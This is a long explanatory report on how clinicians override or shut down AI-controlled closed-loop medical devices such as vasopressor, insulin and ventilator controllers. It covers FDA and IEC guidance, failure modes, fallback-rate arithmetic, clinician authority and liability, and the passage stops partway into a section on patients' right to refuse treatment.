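# Stopping AI-controlled medical devices: who has the authority, what vendor contracts restrict, and who is liable for harm

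## AI systems that run a treatment, and the people around them

A closed-loop medical device measures a patient's condition and automatically adjusts the treatment in response. Insulin pumps that set their own dose are the most familiar kind. Others control the oxygen a ventilator delivers or the pulses an implant sends into the brain. Some run on a short formula and a few on software trained on data, but each takes over a task that a nurse, physician or respiratory therapist would otherwise do by hand.

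In an invented case, a patient in intensive care is receiving norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). Software reads the pressure through a catheter in an artery and adjusts the speed of the infusion pump, aiming for a mean pressure of 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). A nurse lowers the bed and some minutes later sees the pump running much faster than before. The screen shows 65, but an arm cuff reads about 80. She thinks the controller is wrong. She could set the rate herself or switch off automatic control, but stopping the drug altogether would be dangerous because norepinephrine wears off within minutes. The hospital's contract with the vendor forbids staff to change the system without the vendor's approval, and nobody on the night shift knows whether that covers what she wants to do.

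Stopping an AI system that controls treatment raises three questions. The first is who may override the controller (replace its setting with their own while the device keeps treating) or shut it down (end its control altogether), and whether that person can act in time. The second is what the hospital gave up when it signed the vendor's contract. The third is how the law divides the loss between the hospital, the company that designed the system and the clinicians at the bedside if the patient is injured. The relevant law is mainly that of the United States and the European Union. Courts in both have decided few cases about AI that directly controls treatment, so much of any answer must be inferred from older rules about devices and hospital staff.

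### How a closed-loop device works

The device has a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator. In the case above, the sensor is a pressure gauge connected to the artery by a fluid-filled tube, the algorithm is software that compares the reading with the target, and the actuator is the pump. The pump changes the patient's blood pressure, the sensor detects the change, and the cycle repeats.

*The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) describes ordinary ventilator care as a "clinician-in-the-loop" system, in which the clinician reads the measurements, compares them with a goal and adjusts the ventilator. If the patient gets worse while the clinician is out of the room, nothing responds. An automatic controller can respond when the clinician is away, and the clinician's work shifts to choosing the target and watching the system.

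Following the same review, a device counts as closed-loop here only if it adjusts treatment in response to measurements of the patient. Engineers call this physiological closed-loop control, and it has its own international standard, IEC 60601-1-10. A ventilator that reads the oxygen in the patient's blood and changes its oxygen mixture accordingly qualifies, but one that only holds the mixture at the percentage a clinician has set does not. Only closed-loop devices in this sense determine how much treatment a patient gets.

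The commonest control algorithm in industry is the PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms. If e is the error, the target minus the reading, the controller sets the pump rate as

rate = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

where the three K values are constants that an engineer tunes in advance. The first term reacts to the size of the error now, the last to how fast it is changing. The middle term adds up past error, and it goes on growing until the reading reaches the target.

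The pressure gauge was clamped to a pole, so when the nurse lowered the bed by 20 centimetres, the gauge ended up 20 centimetres above the patient's heart, where it read about 15 mmHg too low. The controller received a reading of 50 and raised the dose until the screen showed 65, the physician's target. The software had not failed, but the true pressure was by then about 80.

Von Platen and colleagues describe a 1978 system that adjusted breathing by blood acidity and began to oscillate because its sensor responded too slowly. The target can also cause problems. A controller programmed only to hold carbon dioxide at a set level may do so by delivering breaths large enough to injure the lungs, so many modern ventilators put hard limits on the volume and pressure the algorithm can set.

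Other controllers are more elaborate. An adaptive controller retunes its own constants to the patient, and model predictive control simulates the next stretch of time and picks the setting with the best forecast. Fuzzy controllers turn clinicians' if-then rules into graded responses. People outside engineering would hesitate to call most of these AI, and the nurse faces the same difficulty whichever one is running. The type of controller matters more afterwards, when someone has to explain why the pump sped up. An engineer can work through a PID formula line by line from the logged readings, but no one can read off why a trained neural network produced a particular number.

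### What is on the market

| Treatment | What the device reads and adjusts | Status | Control method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery | Glucose under the skin; insulin rate | On the market. First US approval of a hybrid system in 2016 | PID or model predictive control; some systems adapt to the user |
| Ventilation | Blood oxygen, exhaled carbon dioxide; oxygen mixture, size and rate of breaths | On the market, though what is on sale differs by country | Mostly rules and conventional control |
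| Anaesthetic gas | Exhaled concentration; gas supply | On the market. US approval in 2022 | Conventional control |
| Intravenous anaesthesia | Brain-wave index; drug infusion | Mainly research | PID, fuzzy and predictive control |
| Vasopressor infusion | Arterial pressure; infusion rate | Mainly research | PID and rules |
| Adaptive brain stimulation | Brain signals; electrical pulses | On the market. US approval for epilepsy in 2013, for Parkinson's disease in 2025 | Detection settings and thresholds that clinicians program |
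| Surgical robots | Camera images; instrument movement | Robots on sale mostly follow the surgeon's hands; autonomous soft-tissue surgery is experimental | Machine learning in recent experiments |

"Hybrid" in the first row means that the pump handles the background dose but the user still has to announce meals. Few hospitals have the automatic vasopressor control described in the bedside case, though research teams have tested it on surgical patients. Approved devices don't always stay in use. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Sedasys, a machine that gave the sedative propofol and reduced the dose if the patient stopped responding. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it three years later after weak sales.

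Machine learning is least common in the devices that act most directly on the patient. The drug and ventilator controllers on the market mostly use methods that control engineers already knew in the 1990s. The clearest use of machine learning is in surgical robotics, where in 2025 a Johns Hopkins team reported that a robot trained on recordings of surgery had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of pig gallbladders outside the body.

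The case for letting these devices run is fairly good on narrow measures. Von Platen and colleagues reviewed studies comparing automatic oxygen control with manual care, mostly in newborns. In every study, the automatic system kept patients in the target range at least as well as staff did. However, the studies were small, usually with fewer than sixteen patients, and time in range does not measure survival or complications. Three of the systems had become commercial products by 2020.

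Much less is known about running several control loops at once. In *Fully automated life support* (2018), Klingert, Peter and colleagues kept three healthy pigs under anaesthesia for 72 hours each while fuzzy-logic controllers managed glucose, calcium, blood acidity and breathing, and a simple if-then rule managed fluids. The team let nobody adjust the controlled settings. Glucose and exhaled carbon dioxide stayed in the normal range for 98 per cent of measurements, but calcium for only 73 per cent. The breathing controller used a five-minute average, while the other measurements relied on blood tests taken every two hours, and the team attributed some of the outliers to that delay. Anaesthesia ran at a fixed dose and the team left out vasopressors, so the experiment did not test automated control of the drugs with which a mistake becomes dangerous fastest. Klingert and colleagues acknowledge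 that healthy pigs do not deteriorate the way intensive-care patients do.

### Advice, supervised action and autonomous action

A program that tells a physician "this patient may need more norepinephrine" plays a different role in care from one that turns up the pump. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an FDA discussion paper of 18 August 2026, is the most recent official attempt to describe the difference. It covers devices built on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content. An earlier FDA briefing for its advisers limited such devices to those in which generative methods are "integral to the device's output or functionality", which clearly excludes a PID-controlled pump. The paper's scheme is still useful for closed-loop devices because it sorts devices by what they do.

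The scheme classifies software by how severe the harm could be if someone relies on a wrong output, from limited to severe, and by how independently the software acts. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four levels of independence. Software may give information without directing anyone, such as a score for future heart risk, or give information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to go to the emergency department. It may also act under a health professional's supervision or with full autonomy. Acting here includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders.

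Risk depends on both axes. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting orders for a clot-dissolving stroke drug, which can cause fatal bleeding. Software that only gives information can also rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win FDA clearance, reports that the FDA's paper places advice on adjusting long-acting insulin high on the grid and advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy low. A pump that adjusts insulin itself would sit further along the activity axis than software that recommends an adjustment.

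Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid with ISO 14971, the risk management standard that device companies already use, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. She treats autonomy as a proxy for probability, because a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient when there is less oversight. That seems right but incomplete, because it doesn't account for how often the outputs are wrong. The oxygen controllers held their targets at least as well as staff did, so a more autonomous device could in principle do less harm overall, even though people would have fewer chances to catch any one error.

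The norepinephrine controller clearly takes action, but it is harder to say whether it is supervised or fully autonomous. A nurse is responsible for the patient and can see the screen, but she doesn't approve individual changes and may be looking after someone else when they happen. The device is supervised if that only requires a qualified person to be assigned to watch, but if someone must also notice a bad change soon enough to reverse it, the answer depends on staffing, alarms and the speed of the drug. The paper treats the step from non-directive to directive information as a continuum, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), and the step from supervised to autonomous action looks much the same.

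The FDA asks whether agentic systems, meaning software that plans and carries out several steps by itself, need additional oversight because they leave fewer opportunities for human review. It also raises the possibility of testing such systems' competence. According to Innolitics, the test would cover, among other things, "human checkpoints before irreversible actions", meaning the software should stop and wait for a person before doing something that can't be undone. This would be one item in an evaluation before marketing and would not give a nurse or a hospital any right to halt a device.

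That kind of checkpoint suits the stroke example, where a single decision releases a drug that nobody can take back. It works poorly for an infusion controller. Each rate change is small and a clinician can reverse it within minutes, so no single change would trigger the checkpoint, but an hour of small changes in the wrong direction could injure the patient. For continuous treatment, it would work better to require someone to review the treatment once the total change reaches a set limit.

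The FDA states that its discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change in how it regulates these devices, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers to adopt such ideas. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA does not state how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III, the legal categories that determine how it reviews a device today. The firm also notes that a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices led to an action plan in 2021 and to key guidance only years after that. In the meantime the agency made policy by clearing particular products, and it may be doing so again. Innolitics describes a product from UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, in which a language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines what happens, under a clinician's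 supervision.

Comments on the FDA's generative AI device framework closed on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reported more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported using the two axes to think about risk but opposed using them as "a de facto new classification system". It asked for objective criteria for placing a device, because without them two companies could describe similar products differently. It also warned that sharp category lines would lead companies to design around those lines instead of the risk. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the exercise would "inform the development of future guidance". As far as trade-press coverage shows, the FDA had taken no further formal step by early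 December.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that hospital and physician groups used the comment period to urge the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argued that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is reasonable for testing before sale, but it applies less well to the night shift, when the nurse, unlike the company, could know that the bed had moved.

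### The parties and the basic legal terms

The patient is usually the only person involved who signed no agreement with the vendor and chose none of the settings. The clinicians are the licensed professionals treating the patient, including the physician who set the target and the nurse. The hospital buys the device, trains the staff and writes the rules on who may do what.

The developer designs the AI or the device that contains it, and the vendor signs the contract with the hospital. They are often the same company, but when they are not, the hospital may have no contract with the developer. Many generative devices will run on a general-purpose model that yet another company built and can update. The discussion paper asks how device makers should detect such updates, and Covington notes that the FDA wants comment on contractual arrangements, among other mechanisms.

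In the United States, the FDA decides whether a device may go on sale and on what conditions. In the European Union, private bodies designated by national authorities certify all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, so its approval of a pump does not determine which nurse may switch it off. At one meeting of an FDA advisory committee, RAPS reported, members debated whether accountability for generative AI devices belonged to the FDA, the manufacturers or the health systems that deploy them.

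Four legal terms recur whenever one of these parties has to pay for an injury.

- **Negligence** is a failure to take the care that a reasonably competent person or institution would have taken, where that failure causes injury.
- **Product liability** is the responsibility of those who make or sell a product for injuries that a defect in it causes, whether the defect lies in the design, the manufacture or the warnings.
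- **Vicarious liability** makes an employer answer for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work.
- **Indemnity** is a promise by one party to cover another party's losses from specified claims.

More than one of these can apply to the same injury. If the patient with the misread pressure had a stroke, a lawyer might allege that the nurse was negligent in leaving the gauge where it was, that the hospital was vicariously liable for her negligence, and that the device was defective because it never checked the arterial reading against the cuff. Each claim needs its own proof, and the standard of care may become harder to define. The FDA's paper considers judging a generative device against an average clinician, but DHInsights, a digital-health publication, notes that nobody has worked out how that comparison would fit with liability for harm.

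Indemnity is an agreement between the companies that the patient usually doesn't see. If the hospital had promised to indemnify the vendor for claims arising from use of the system, and the patient sued the vendor and won, the hospital would owe the vendor the damages, provided a court enforced the clause.

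## What it means to override or shut down a treatment device

The nurse who distrusts the norepinephrine controller can do several things that her colleagues would all call stopping it. Some leave the software in control of the pump, and those that end its control have very different effects on the patient.

### Five ways to intervene

She can correct a single output, for example by changing the pump rate from the controller's 12 millilitres an hour to 8. That would be enough with software that makes one decision, such as proposing an antibiotic dose. A closed-loop device, however, calculates a new output every cycle, and her gauge still reads 15 mmHg too low. As the pressure falls, the controller registers an error and raises the rate again. Her correction lasts only if the developer programmed the device to keep a manually entered rate for a while.

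Changing the target is also an override, and it lasts longer. If the gauge reads 15 too low, a target of 50 would bring the true pressure to the 65 that the physician wanted. But if a colleague later raises the bed, the gauge becomes accurate again and the controller lowers the true pressure to 50. Changing the target makes sense when the controller works properly and the physician wants a different result, but it is a poor way to compensate for a bad reading.

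When the nurse returns the pump to manual control, automatic adjustment stops but the treatment continues. She sets the rate herself, and the pump infuses at that rate until somebody changes it. This is probably what she wants, provided she has another way to measure blood pressure, such as the arm cuff.

Stopping the treatment means halting the pump, which leaves the controller with nothing to control but also cuts off the patient's drug. A large red stop button is easy to find in an emergency, but pressing it on this pump may be more dangerous than using any other control within reach.

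A company or a hospital's IT department may also be able to disable the software remotely, perhaps after finding a defect in every installed copy, but they cannot see the patient when they do so. The effect on the patient depends on what the pump does when commands stop arriving, and the pump may be unable to distinguish a deliberate remote shutdown from a broken cable.

### Why "stop" differs between devices

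A ventilator has nested control loops. Von Platen and colleagues distinguish loops that regulate the machine from loops that regulate the patient's physiology. Turning off automatic oxygen control removes only the physiological loop. The ventilator still delivers breaths, and the loops that regulate the machine still hold the gas mixture steady. Turning off the whole ventilator ends breathing support, so a patient who cannot breathe unaided immediately needs someone to squeeze a hand-operated bag.

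Stopping an insulin pump has little immediate effect because insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours. If the pump has given too much, the user may also need sugar. If nobody restarts the pump, a person with type 1 diabetes can within hours develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Turning off only the automatic mode typically returns the pump to a background rate that the user or a clinician programmed earlier. This is usually better when the glucose sensor is at fault.

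Implants have no buttons, so clinicians change their settings with an external programmer. Patients may carry a simpler controller. On an adaptive brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease, turning off automatic adjustment can leave constant stimulation running, while turning off stimulation lets tremor and stiffness return. Holding a magnet over most pacemakers makes them pace at a fixed rate, but holding one over most implanted defibrillators suspends shocks without changing their pacing.

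Stopping a surgical robot normally means freezing its arms. This may do no harm between two steps of an operation. But if an instrument is holding a bleeding vessel shut, its grip must stay closed when the arms freeze, and if the robot has cut halfway through a duct, a surgeon has to deal with the unfinished cut. The robot has no equivalent of a background rate to fall back on, so a safe stop requires a surgeon who can take over the instruments or operate by hand.

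### What the FDA asks of developers

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is guidance for companies that want to market these devices. Its examples include automatic control of anaesthesia, oxygen, blood pressure, insulin and body temperature. Parts of it may apply to implants, though the FDA notes that their long-term use raises further issues. Surgical robots would normally fall outside it because they control the movement of instruments rather than a physiological variable.

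The guidance is not binding. "Should" in an FDA guidance document indicates a recommendation, and a developer may choose another method that satisfies the law. However, the FDA's quality regulation does require developers to control the design process. The FDA revised that regulation, effective February 2026, to incorporate the international standard ISO 13485.

Automatic control should begin only when the device has enough information about the patient. The FDA calls this information the entrance criteria, and it can come from the user, other equipment or the device itself. For the norepinephrine controller, sensible criteria would include a clean arterial signal and a recent check of the gauge's height. The FDA uses "exit criteria", somewhat misleadingly, to mean the information the device gives the user when an automatic mode is ending, including the patient's state, the device's state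 and the amount of treatment delivered. If a device has several automatic modes, the developer should also define the conditions for switching between them and show the user which mode is running.

**Fault detection.** The developer should then work out what can go wrong and how the device will detect it. The FDA's list of hazards includes motion artefacts, inaccurate sensors, lost communication, accumulated delays, cyberattacks and a pump that delivers something other than the amount the algorithm ordered. RAPS reported that GE asked the agency to add calibration drift to the guidance's list of sensor problems and Medtronic asked it to add sensor failure. The final version includes both. A device that monitors its sensor for such faults would detect a disconnected arterial line, but probably not the nurse's misplaced gauge, which produced a normal-looking signal and a believable number.

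**Fallback mode.** A device should enter its fallback mode when it detects a fault that prevents safe automatic control. In the FDA's example, a sensor disconnects and the device alerts the user while continuing to deliver the drug at a predetermined level. The fallback mode should not make it harder for the user to take over. If it depends on a person's response, the developer should consider how quickly that person can react, whether they can reach the controls and what training they need. The FDA also recommends testing whether users can perform the expected tasks.

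A fallback mode doesn't help when the device fails to detect a fault. The nurse's controller detected nothing wrong, so it would have kept raising the dose and then held it until a person ended automatic control. A developer still has to provide a manual way to do that, even if the fallback mode is excellent.

**Limits, logs and alarms.** To restrict the harm a controller can do before anyone intervenes, the FDA suggests limits on the delivery rate, how fast it changes and the total amount over time. The total should include treatment the body has not yet responded to, which matters particularly for insulin. An oxygen controller should never deliver a mixture below 21 per cent oxygen, roughly the level in ordinary air. The log should record changes of mode, entries into fallback mode, clinicians' interventions and anything users enter, so that investigators can work out the cause of an injury.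 For alarms, the FDA refers developers to a separate international standard.

**User interface.** Automatic control can hide a patient's decline by compensating for it. A nurse adjusting the dose manually would notice having to keep raising it, or a falling blood pressure would set off an alarm, but an automatic device can keep the pressure on target while the dose climbs. The FDA therefore recommends that devices show current and past amounts of treatment, with alarms where necessary, and warn the user when they are near their limits, such as when a pump has run at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. In the norepinephrine case, the screen showed a pressure of exactly 65, and only the pump's speed suggested a problem.

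When the device enters fallback mode, the interface should show why and which mode is now running. The user also needs the recent vital signs, the amount of drug already given and a way to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any treatment they gave in the meantime. Otherwise, the software could leave those doses out of its count and exceed a limit on the total dose.

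**Labelling and training.** The instructions should describe each fallback mode, what triggers it and what the user should do. They should explain how to change the target and the operating mode, how to check every mode after a software update, and who can see the logs. Training should cover how to leave automatic mode when the treatment looks wrong, even if no alarm has sounded. A nurse who follows those instructions is operating the device as its developer intended, but hospital rules or a contract may not permit her to do so.

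Some developers may prefer to rely on a warning in the manual that tells users to watch for danger and intervene. The FDA recommends that they submit test results showing that this works as a safety measure, and that they test for problems such as automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it.

The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, and the FDA advises developers to discuss learned controllers with it before applying. The FDA does ask them to describe the model's architecture and training, how they split the data between training and testing, and whether the patients in the data resemble those the device will treat. This information would help a reviewer judge whether the controller is likely to work, but it doesn't establish how the controller should behave when it treats a patient unlike any in its training data. The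 fallback and interface recommendations apply to any algorithm, and they may matter more for a learned controller because its errors are harder to predict.

### What IEC 60601-1-10 adds

The FDA takes its definition of fallback mode from IEC 60601-1-10, the part of the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) that deals with physiologic closed-loop controllers. Compliance is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires it, but a developer who claims to comply must do whatever the standard marks with "shall". The standard covers neural networks as well as conventional, adaptive and fuzzy controllers. According to its introduction, classical software validation may not be enough to ensure acceptable risk in all clinical conditions.

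Several of its requirements affect whether a person can understand a controller well enough to stop it. The IEC requires developers to describe the modes of operation, supply a block diagram and explain how the system works. They must also characterise how responses vary between patients and within one patient over time. Where practicable, they must do this with a mathematical model and justify its use. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device regulation, the standard also requires alarms where a fallback is necessary, and limits on the controller's output where safety requires them.

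The device must provide a way to record at least the target, the controller's output, the measured variable and any other patient measurement the controller uses. The IEC lets the level of detail and the length of the record depend on the device's hazards. A log with only these minimum values could show that the pump slowed at 02:14 without showing whether the nurse or the software slowed it. A log with everything on the FDA's longer list would show which of them did.

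The standard also distinguishes closed-loop control from a safety interlock. Equipment that stops an opioid infusion when the patient's blood oxygen falls too low is not a physiologic closed-loop system if it can only stop the drug. It becomes one if it also restarts or increases the infusion in response to the patient. A developer could add such an interlock to a closed-loop device as an independent check. But an interlock that cut off norepinephrine completely could do more harm than the fault that triggered it.

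In Europe, CENELEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2021) adopted the IEC's 2020 amendment without modification. The Johner Institute notes that the EU has not harmonised the standard under the Medical Device Regulation, so a device that meets the standard is not presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The regulation requires developers to take appropriate measures to eliminate or reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible, but lets them choose between stopping, holding and some other fallback. One of its rules puts certain treatment devices, including closed-loop systems, in class III, the highest-risk class. The Johner Institute thinks a literal reading of this rule would absurdly include ventilators and dialysis machines.

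### How automatic vasopressor control fails

In *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) sort the failures of these systems into problems with sensors, algorithms and the connections between components. They consider sensor reliability the main influence on the loop's stability. In one early system that relied on intermittent cuff readings, monitoring failures interrupted automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because of shivering. Finger cuffs give continuous readings but work badly when blood vessels in the hand narrow, which vasopressors can cause. Arterial catheters give the steadiest signal, but a gauge at the wrong height biases every reading, as it did in the nurse's case.

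A missing signal is easier to detect than a biased one, but the software still has to do something during the gap. Felippe and colleagues consider reusing the last reading acceptable during a very short interruption but hazardous during a longer one. A controller working from a reading of 68 taken ten minutes ago would leave the dose unchanged, even if the patient's condition had since changed.

The algorithm can fail even when the sensor works. A PID controller's integral term, its running total of past error, may keep growing after the pump has reached its maximum rate. Once the pressure recovers, the accumulated error keeps the dose too high for a while. Engineers call this integral windup and prevent it by limiting or freezing the sum. They need to do the same while a clinician has manual control. Otherwise the controller may keep accumulating error and change the dose suddenly when the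 clinician turns it back on.

More sophisticated software can make blood pressure control worse. Felippe and colleagues describe DIVA, a system that chose between two vasopressors during caesarean births, and its successor ADIVA, which also adjusted the speed of each injection according to the pressure trend. ADIVA's median error was 13.1 per cent, against 9.5 per cent for DIVA, and its pressure readings varied more. The reviewers attribute this to noise in the finger-cuff signal, which ADIVA treated as a real trend.

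Connection failures matter most for the design of a stop control. Two of the reviewed studies documented communication failures between the control software and the infusion pump, which can delay or prevent a dose change. If a nurse presses "stop" on the controller's screen while the link to the pump is faulty, the command may never arrive, and she would need to stop the pump directly. The reviewers recommend that the pump acknowledge every command and that a watchdog timer switch the system to a safe mode when regular signals stop.

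All these faults can produce nearly the same pressure reading, and a nurse has no time to find out which one has occurred before acting. She needs a response that is reasonably safe whichever component has failed.

### Stopping, holding or switching to a preset rate

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A patient's mean arterial pressure is 70 mmHg on norepinephrine (noradrenaline in British usage) and would be 45 without it. After the pump stops, the drug's effect halves every two minutes. The pressure after t minutes is therefore

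pressure = 45 + 25 × 2^(−t/2)

It falls below 65 after about 39 seconds and reaches 57.5 after two minutes.

The same calculation works for a change of rate if the drug's effect is proportional to the dose and adjusts at the same speed:

pressure = final + (initial − final) × 2^(−t/2)

Here "final" means the pressure at which the patient would eventually settle. If the physician's preset rate is four-fifths of the rate that produced 70 mmHg, it adds 20 mmHg instead of 25, so the pressure settles at 65 mmHg.

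In one scenario, the sensor fails while the dose is correct. In the other, the controller has been giving the patient the drug at twice the correct rate, so the drug adds 50 mmHg and the true pressure is 95 mmHg.

| Scenario and response | At once | After 2 min | After 4 min | After 10 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor failed: stop the pump | 70 | 57.5 | 51.3 | 45.8 |
| Sensor failed: hold the last rate | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
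| Sensor failed: switch to the preset rate | 70 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 65.2 |
| Overdosing: stop the pump | 95 | 70 | 57.5 | 46.6 |
| Overdosing: hold the last rate | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Overdosing: switch to the preset rate | 95 | 80 | 72.5 | 65.9 |

Holding the last rate works best when only the sensor has failed, but it doesn't correct an overdose. Stopping the pump corrects the overdose fastest and brings the pressure to 70 after two minutes, but forty seconds later the pressure is below 65 and still falling. A nurse who stayed at the bedside with a reliable reading could stop the pump for two minutes and restart it at the correct rate, which would work better than the preset rate. If she is called away after pressing stop, the patient's pressure ends up close to 45.

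The preset rate is never the best choice in the table after two minutes, but it avoids the worst results. This is a strong reason to prefer it as a fallback, because the device often can't detect which scenario it is in. The two scenarios can also occur together. If a sensor reads too low for ten minutes and then disconnects, it will already have raised the dose, and holding the last rate would continue the overdose.

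A preset rate can go out of date, however. If the physician chose it when the patient needed only half as much drug, it would add 10 mmHg instead of 20 and the pressure would settle at 55. If the patient began to bleed and the pressure without the drug fell from 45 to 30, the original preset rate would keep the pressure at only 50, while holding the correct earlier rate would keep it at 55. Staff would have to review the preset as the patient's needs changed, and the fallback mode would still only give them time to respond. A limit on the automatic dose would also help. If the controller could never exceed one and a half times the correct rate, the overdose in this example could not raise the pressure above 82.5.

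Real patients respond less neatly than the formula suggests. Felippe and colleagues report that a change in the norepinephrine rate takes three to five minutes to have an effect. The speed in the illustration is comparable, with about 65 per cent of the eventual change happening within three minutes and 82 per cent within five. A clinician who changes the rate and checks the screen thirty seconds later will see little difference, and may make a second correction before the first has taken effect.

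### How much the device does without a person

Felippe and colleagues treat human involvement as a matter of degree. Advisory systems recommend a dose, semi-closed systems wait for a clinician to confirm it, and highly autonomous systems change the dose themselves but allow an emergency override. If nobody responds, an advisory or semi-closed system leaves the pump at its existing rate, much like holding the last rate in the table, while an autonomous system's controller keeps running. So only an autonomous system requires someone to override the software to stop a bad dose change.

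Requiring confirmation for every change would make the stop control less important, but it would also bring back the delays and workload that automation was meant to remove. According to a narrative review, patients in studies of PID control for norepinephrine had low blood pressure for less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with 12 to 26 per cent under manual control. The review did not formally assess bias, so these figures don't show how every hospital would fare. They do suggest that an unnecessary shutdown could leave a patient with low blood pressure for longer, so a nurse should be able to restore automatic control safely once she has found and fixed the problem.

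Felippe and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who watches the controller, what should trigger a manual takeover, and how staff should record it. Published studies often describe overrides and takeover times without measuring them, so it is hard to estimate how often a stop control would be needed or how well it would work.

### What a usable stop control must do

A drug infusion device needs separate controls for ending automatic adjustment and for stopping the drug. The labels should describe the result. "Automatic control off, infusion continues at 8 mL/h" is much safer than "stop" because the nurse can see what the patient will receive. The control that ends automatic adjustment should offer the preset rate, let her change it, and not make her work through several menus while the old rate continues. On a ventilator, the equivalent control would keep the breaths coming at fixed settings.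 A surgical robot would need one that holds the instruments safely until a surgeon takes over.

The control must also work when the software or network has failed, so at least one version of it must act directly on the pump. The pump should then reject further automatic commands until a person deliberately turns automatic control back on. Otherwise the controller could undo the nurse's decision on its next cycle. The screen should confirm that the change reached the pump, and the log should record who made it and when. A device without such a control may raise a question of defective design.

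The information the FDA recommends for fallback mode would be just as useful after a manual shutdown. The nurse needs to see recent vital signs and how much drug the patient has received. She also needs a way to enter any treatment she gave by hand before automatic control resumes. If the original problem was the gauge, she should also have to confirm its height, because restarting the controller with the same false reading would repeat the overdose.

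Remote disabling needs a different procedure because the person giving the command is not at the bedside. For a defect that poses no immediate danger, the company could prevent new patients from starting on automatic control and alert the wards already using it, so that a clinician is present when each running system switches to manual. If the defect is causing overdoses, waiting for a clinician may be worse, and the pumps could switch to their preset rates at once and sound an alarm. A remote command should not simply cut off the drug.

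## Who may order the AI to stop

The nurse may hesitate to end the norepinephrine pump's automatic adjustment even if the pump has a good control for doing so. The device's design and who has the passwords determine whether she can use the control, but she also needs authority under her licence, the physician's orders and the hospital's rules. She may even have a duty to use it, in which case she is at fault if she leaves the controller running. If her manager objects to her using it, she will want to know whether anything protects her job.

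The ability to stop a device, permission to stop it, the duty to stop it and legal protection for doing so often belong to different people. An engineer with the service password can disable the controller but is not licensed to change a patient's treatment. A dying patient may be entitled to have a defibrillator turned off but be unable to do it. In the United States, negligence law covers the duty fairly thoroughly. Legal protection for people who stop a device is much less complete, and recent bills on overriding medical AI have tried to add it.

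### Where permission comes from

A clinician's professional licence sets the outer limit of their authority to stop the AI. Each US state defines what a registered nurse, respiratory therapist or physician may do, known as their scope of practice. An intensive-care nurse routinely adjusts a vasopressor within limits that a physician has ordered, but normally does not decide to start the drug. Most of these laws predate closed-loop infusion, so a nurse's authority to end automatic control is inferred from her authority over the drug.

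A nurse's authority to set the infusion rate by hand depends on the physician's order. An order for "norepinephrine, 2 to 12 mL/h, adjust to a mean pressure of 65" lets her lower the rate herself. If the order is "automatic control, target 65", it doesn't specify what rate to run after she switches the controller off, and any number she picks is arguably a prescribing decision. A physician can avoid this problem by writing the manual range and the preset rate into the same order.

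Hospital policy can restrict what the licence and the order allow, but it cannot permit anything the licence does not. For example, it can require a call to the physician before anyone switches the device out of automatic mode. It also sets the chain of command for a nurse's objections, typically the charge nurse, then a more senior physician, then an administrator on call. The vendor's contract may restrict staff further.

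A device's labelling describes its intended users and how they should operate it, but it does not license anyone, and US clinicians may generally depart from it when treating a patient. However, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA restrict use of a particular device to people with specific training, or to certain facilities, if the agency decides that safety requires this.

Sedasys, the propofol sedation machine, had this stricter kind of labelling. Propofol's label restricts its use for sedation to people trained in general anaesthesia who are not also carrying out the procedure. Sedasys let the team performing a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy sedate fairly healthy adults without an anaesthetist operating the machine, but its label required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available to help or advise.

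That condition specified who had to be nearby if the sedation went too deep, but not who could overrule whom. If the anaesthetist had wanted to stop and the endoscopist had wanted to continue, they would have had to look to their licences and the hospital's policy to settle it. A similar condition on a vasopressor controller could require an intensive-care physician to be within a few minutes' reach, which would help the night nurse more than another warning to monitor the patient.

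### The patient's refusal

An adult capable of making the decision may refuse medical treatment, including treatment already under way, even if everyone else disagrees. In *Cruzan* (1990) the US Supreme Court assumed that the Constitution protects the right to refuse life-sustaining treatment, and state law supports that right more firmly. A surrogate, usually a relative, decides for a sedated patient in intensive care.

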